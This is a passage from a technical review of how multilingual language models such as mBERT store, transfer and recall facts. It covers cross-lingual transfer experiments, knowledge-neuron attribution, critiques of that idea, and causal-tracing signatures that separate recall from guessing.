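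The 25.0 percent is shaky, however. With hard distractors, the model got only about 24 of the Persian-related facts (21.1 percent) right in English, so the 25.0 percent represents just six correct Persian answers. The low English score matters more, because a model cannot transfer facts it never learned.

The English score is probably low because the English text rarely mentions these subjects. The typical Persian-related subject appears 284 times in the English text and the typical general subject 196,000 times, while both appear about equally often in the Persian text. In the model without Persian mentions, subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in English showed almost no transfer. For subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions, the model's accuracy on facts it knew in English was 46 to 51 percent. With all the Persian text, accuracy reached 82 percent for the most frequent of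 these subjects.

Oji and colleagues changed the Persian text but not the English text, so they did not show directly that English mentions cause transfer. Famous subjects may also be easier to guess, even with hard distractors. A better test would be to remove some of the famous subjects from the English text and retrain.

### What this means for mBERT

The Persian experiment makes the facts absent from mBERT's Wikipedias harder to interpret. Removing sentences that named both the subject and the answer eliminated less than half of the accuracy the model gained from Persian text about the subjects. Oji and colleagues suggest that it learned the rest from the wider document. One sentence may name a poet, and the next may say "She was born in Shiraz". A model can therefore learn a fact from a text even if no sentence contains both names.

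Zhao and colleagues searched longer passages, which would catch some of these cases. But the Wikipedia search depended on the names in mLAMA, whereas Oji and colleagues looked for several spellings and shorter forms of each name. mBERT may therefore have learned a fact from text in the same language even when the Wikipedia search finds nothing. A safer test would count only facts whose subject never appears in that language's text under any name.

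Typed querying on mLAMA uses lists longer than a set of five answers, but most of the entries are as easy to rule out as random distractors. A model may therefore get many answers right that it would miss if it had to choose between similar cities or competing companies.

The Persian experiment does not show how much transfer occurs in mBERT or XLM-R, which are masked models that learned all their languages at once rather than one after another. Persian and English also have no letters in common. Transfer could be much easier between English and Dutch, where many names are identical.

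### Shared scripts and shared tokens

Experiments that control both the facts and the languages suggest that shared tokens matter a great deal. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained decoder models on two languages at once and added 2,048 invented facts, such as what a fictional company sells. Because the facts were invented, the researchers knew exactly how often the model had seen each one in each language. They fitted the model's accuracy in language A to

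accuracy = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of texts about the fact in the two languages. The ratio β_B / β_A measures how much a text in language B helps compared with one in A. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9 percent for English and Arabic and 1.9 percent for English and Russian, in models with 360 million parameters. At 0.9 percent, a thousand texts in one language help about as much as nine in the other. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the ratio was still only 5.9 percent.

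To isolate the effect of tokens, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that every token had a different number in each copy. The ratio was −2.6 percent, effectively zero, but it rose to 82.7 percent when they forced matching tokens to share half the values in their vectors.

Transfer worked well without shared characters in the earlier "Fake-English" experiment. But that experiment tested a masked model's general language skills, so the contrast does not prove that masked models fail to transfer facts in the same way.

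Even when two languages share names, a model may not recall in one language the facts it learned in the other. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained tiny models on invented languages that shared the names of people, cities and years but no other words. The models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language in which they had learned them, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 percent, depending on the training text.

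Transfer was worse when the language was a good clue to the answer, as when Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often than German text does. When Blum and colleagues added new facts to make each answer equally common in both languages, transfer improved. Transfer was also worse when the languages were easy to tell apart. In models that read one character at a time, writing one language's templates in capitals reduced it. This suggests that Afrikaans and Dutch should share facts more easily than Greek and English, but these models had only about two million parameters and learned four kinds of fact.

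## Looking inside the model for stored facts

Retraining a model without certain facts takes a lot of compute and requires the original training text. Researchers can more easily examine the model's internal values as it fills in a blank, to see which parts of the network produce the answer. If the model uses different parts to recall a person's birthplace than to guess it from their name, those values could distinguish a recalled answer from a correct guess, which P@1 scores the same.

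### Reading an answer from every layer

Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020) made an early attempt to look for facts in each layer of BERT, instead of only in its final output. In *BERTnesia*, they kept the parameters of the smaller BERT fixed and trained a separate output component to read predictions from each of its 12 layers. P@1 on LAMA rose with depth, slowly at first and much faster after the eighth layer.

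Some right answers ranked first at an earlier layer but not at the last one. For "Rocky Balboa was born in ___", "Philadelphia" ranked first at the tenth layer but 26th at the last. Of the T-REx facts that BERT got right at some layer, it got about 18 percent wrong at the last layer.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that tests of the last layer underestimate BERT's knowledge. But counting a fact as correct if any layer gets it right gives BERT twelve attempts, so lucky guesses raise the total. Each output component also has about 24 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia text, so some associations may come from that component rather than from BERT.

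### Feed-forward layers and active neurons

Each of BERT's layers has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, for example from the subject's name to the blank. The feed-forward part then processes the vector at each position separately. According to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, the feed-forward parts hold about two thirds of a typical model's parameters, which is one reason to look for facts there. Leaving out a constant term, they compute

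FF(x) = Σ_i m_i v_i, where m_i = f(x · k_i)

Here x is the vector at one position, k_i and v_i are vectors the model learned in training, and f turns negative numbers into zero or nearly zero. Each pair of k_i and v_i belongs to one neuron, and m_i is that neuron's activation. A neuron is active when x resembles its k_i. The layer multiplies each v_i by its neuron's activation and adds the result to its output. Depending on its v_i, an active neuron can make a particular token, such as "Dublin", more likely. The smaller BERT has 3,072 such neurons in each layer, or 36,864 in total.

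Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer decoder model. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. Passages that activated lower-layer neurons often ended with the same word, while those that activated upper-layer neurons more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

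A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the top-ranked token in a layer's combined output was not the top-ranked token for any single neuron, so one neuron rarely determines an answer.

### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to find the neurons behind individual facts in the smaller BERT. They used 27,738 one-token facts from ParaRel, each in several wordings. For a fact such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), their method works as follows:

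1. Give BERT each of the prompts about Ireland's capital.
2. For each prompt, raise a neuron's activation at the blank from zero to its normal value in 20 steps, and add up the effect on the probability of "Dublin". The total is the neuron's attribution score.
3. Keep the neurons that score more than a fifth of the highest score.
4. Discard neurons that pass for only a few of the prompts, since these may respond to a particular wording.

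In mathematical terms, the attribution score is

Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ (∂P(αw̄)/∂w) dα

where w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P(αw̄) is the probability of the right answer when the activation is a fraction α of normal. If all the other neurons stay fixed, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the probability that the right answer would lose without this neuron.

The method found an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. Dai and colleagues adjusted the threshold in the last step until the average for each relation was between two and five, so the small number is not a discovery about BERT. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

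The researchers then changed the activations and measured the probability of the right answer. For comparison, they did the same with neurons chosen only for being highly active.

| Change | Knowledge neurons | Highly active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Activation set to zero | −29.0% | −1.5% |
| Activation doubled | +31.2% | −1.3% |

These are relative changes, so setting the neurons to zero would typically lower a probability of 50 percent to about 35 percent, and the answer might still rank first. The comparison is also somewhat unfair because Dai and colleagues chose the knowledge neurons for their effect on the right answer, so changing them was bound to have some effect.

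A test on new text from the web avoids part of this problem. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 when the researchers masked the object in texts that named both the subject and the object. It was 0.019 when they masked a random word in texts collected for the subject alone. The relation mattered too. The neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 5.77 when "Dublin" was masked in "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland", but 1.27 when it was masked in a sentence that called Dublin an iconic destination. They evidently respond to more than the two names, though some of them may just respond to the word "capital".

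Dai and colleagues also rewrote facts. They edited the v_i vectors of a fact's knowledge neurons by subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding eight times the vector for a new one. The new answer then ranked first in 34.4 percent of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. This confirms that the neurons influence the answer, but it is weaker evidence that they had stored the old fact, because the edit itself supplies the new answer.

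### Neurons shared between languages

If a multilingual model stores a fact once for all languages, prompts in different languages should activate some of the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, adapted the attribution method to mBERT and to mGPT, a multilingual decoder model. They located neurons for the same mLAMA facts in English and Chinese and kept those found in both. Most of these shared neurons were in the last one or two layers.

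The researchers tested the neurons by suppressing them and by amplifying them. For each edit, they divided the change in the intended fact's probability by the change in an unrelated fact's probability. They added the two ratios, so edits that affected both facts equally would score 2. The table gives mBERT's results.

| Neurons changed | English facts | Chinese facts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both languages | 2.36 | 7.18 |
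| Located with the other language | 2.14 | 2.29 |
| Each language's neurons in turn | 3.80 | 4.09 |

Chen and colleagues say the shared neurons store facts "in a form that transcends language". The Chinese result supports this, but in English the shared neurons affected the intended fact hardly more than an unrelated one. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) also objects that Chen and colleagues used only one prompt per fact, although models' answers vary considerably with the wording. Requiring a neuron to appear in two languages removes some neurons tied to one wording, but perhaps not all.

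Zhao and colleagues compared mBERT's neuron activations across the 30 languages where it answered most accurately. For each correct answer, they measured activations at the blank and subtracted the average for other correct facts with the same relation. They kept the 50 neurons that differed most from this average, then used the Jaccard index to measure how much the lists for the same fact overlapped between two languages.

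The index averaged 0.24 across language pairs and was 0.21 for English and Chinese. For two lists of 50 neurons, an index of 0.24 means about 19 in common, and 0.21 means about 17. Random lists would share fewer than one. But neurons whose activation varies widely could appear on many lists regardless of the fact, so the overlap between lists for different facts would be a better baseline than chance.

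The patterns also differed from fact to fact. For the prompt about where William Pitt the Younger used to work, mBERT's active neurons were similar in English and German, and similar in Indonesian and Malay, but differed between the two pairs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that mBERT represents some facts in a shared way across languages and others separately. (They call the separate kind "language-independent", but Chen and colleagues use that term for shared neurons.) Unlike the overlap in correct answers, the overlap in neurons did not follow geography.

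English and Chinese had similar active neurons for some facts, although their average similarity was low. This often happened when the prompts or answers shared tokens such as "Google". Like matching answers, similar neurons are not necessarily evidence of a shared fact. Neurons that make "Google" a more likely answer are probably active in both languages even if mBERT copied the name from the subject.

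### Stored facts or word patterns?

The main objection to knowledge neurons is that the same method also finds neurons for things that are not facts. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to English grammar in BERT. They found one neuron associated with "this" and "that", and another with "these" and "those". The grammar neurons were as localised as the factual ones and lay in the same top layers.

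Suppressing the plural neuron made words such as "these", "both" and "several" less likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but usually precedes a plural one. The neuron's effect therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Suppression also changed at most 5.2 percent of BERT's choices between singular and plural.

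Niu and colleagues argue that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. As further evidence, they used ROME, an editing method for decoder models, to change Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still generated the statement that Ottawa is the capital of Canada.

This is good evidence that locating a few influential neurons is not the same as finding a fact, but feed-forward layers could still store facts. A model could store the link from Canada to Ottawa separately from the link from Ottawa to Canada, and the edit might have changed only one. The 5.2 percent figure also comes from grammar, where many other neurons may support the right choice.

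Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, raises a related objection based on the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, a decoder model. Many of the same neurons had high attribution scores in nearly all of 20 prompts about different facts. If these neurons stored the facts, one would expect the probability of the right answer to fall without them, but setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised it by eight points on average. Balogh leaves open whether this applies to BERT. Dai and colleagues' results suggest that it may not, since the neurons they identified for different relations hardly overlapped and suppressing them lowered the right answer's probability.

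Chen, Cao and colleagues, several of whom worked on the study of mBERT, have since revised the idea. In *Knowledge Localization* (2024), they located neurons for different wordings of the same fact in three decoder models. In Llama 3 8B, 77 percent of facts were inconsistent under all three location methods, meaning that the paraphrases had few neurons in common. Even for the consistent facts, fewer than a fifth of the neurons appeared with more than one wording.

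They propose that neurons are tied to a particular wording of the query rather than to a fact, and that attention selects which neurons to use. This would explain why an edit often fails on a paraphrase. But it abandons what made the original claim attractive, the idea that a fact has a few neurons of its own. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) adds that single neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated facts, and recommends studying "features", patterns across many neurons.

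### Internal signatures of recall and guessing

Another approach compares the model's internal activity when it recalls a fact with its activity when it guesses. Saynova and colleagues did this in three decoder models, GPT-2 XL and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, using only English prompts. They sorted the models' predictions into four groups:

- **Exact recall:** correct answers about well-known subjects that stayed among the top three under at least five wordings, with no detected cue in the name or prompt.
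- **Surface cues:** equally stable answers about people, towns and companies with invented names, where the filters found one kind of cue.
- **Guesswork:** answers of the right type that were not stable across wordings.
- **Ordinary text:** continuations of Wikipedia sentences that did not call for a fact.

They then used causal tracing. This method adds random noise to the subject's name, which usually lowers the probability of the original answer, and restores one part of the network at a time to its normal state. The part's importance is the share of the lost probability that returns:

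(P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_normal − P_corrupted)

If noise lowers a probability from 60 to 10 percent and restoring one part brings it back to 35 percent, that part recovers half the loss. In a separate test, the researchers blocked information from the subject's tokens from reaching the last position, where the model predicts the answer. The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL.

| Group | Most important part in causal tracing | Largest fall in probability without the subject |
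|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Middle feed-forward layers, at the subject's last token | About 80% |
| Surface cues | No single part | No clear fall |
| Guesswork | Late layers, at the prompt's last token | About 40% |
| Ordinary text | Late layers, at the prompt's last token | About 7% |

An equal mix of answers from recall, surface cues and guesswork produced nearly the same causal tracing pattern as answers from recall alone. Results averaged over correct answers could therefore look like evidence of recall even if most of the answers came from surface cues or guesswork.

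A small classifier could identify the group from the tracing results in 72 to 78 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent by chance. It might not detect guessing in LAMA as well. The subjects in the surface-cue group are all invented, while those in the recall group are real and well known, so the classifier may partly detect whether a name is familiar. Guessing is harder to detect when the model has often seen a real person's name but guesses their birthplace from it.

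Diffusion language models, which also fill in masks, show a recall pattern similar to the one Saynova and colleagues reported, although that study did not test masked models. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. They found that early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token were important, as in comparable decoder models, but the effect was weaker and more spread out. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also traces factual lookup in LLaDA to early feed-forward layers, using masks instead of noise.

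Dai and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both examined only the blank. If BERT retrieves facts at the subject's name and passes them to the blank, these studies may have found neurons that help produce the answer rather than those that store the fact. Two languages could then share a stored fact but use different neurons to express it. They could also share neurons that favour the same answer without sharing the stored fact.

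### Why a signature cannot certify a fact

Looking inside a model can help explain why it answered correctly. When BERT correctly predicts "French" for an actor, it is probably giving a common answer if the prediction hardly depends on the actor's name. Recall is more plausible if the prediction depends on the middle layers' activations at the name.

Knowledge neurons are weaker evidence, because attribution can find influential neurons for any answer a researcher specifies. Chen and colleagues note in their study of mBERT that the method works even when the model gives the wrong answer, because the calculation uses the recorded one. Finding neurons for "Dublin" therefore does not show that the model knows Ireland's capital.

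A recall signature also doesn't show whether the answer is true. A model that has often read a false birthplace could recall it in the same way as a true one, so someone still has to check the answer against a reliable source. Saynova and colleagues sorted their examples using tests based on names, popularity and stability across wordings, so any mistakes in those tests carry over to the signatures.

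Oji and colleagues have published versions of their models trained with and without the Persian sentences about the same subjects, which could provide an independent check. If a recall signature for a Persian prompt reflects facts learned from those sentences, it should be weaker in the version trained without them, though some of it might remain for facts carried over from English.
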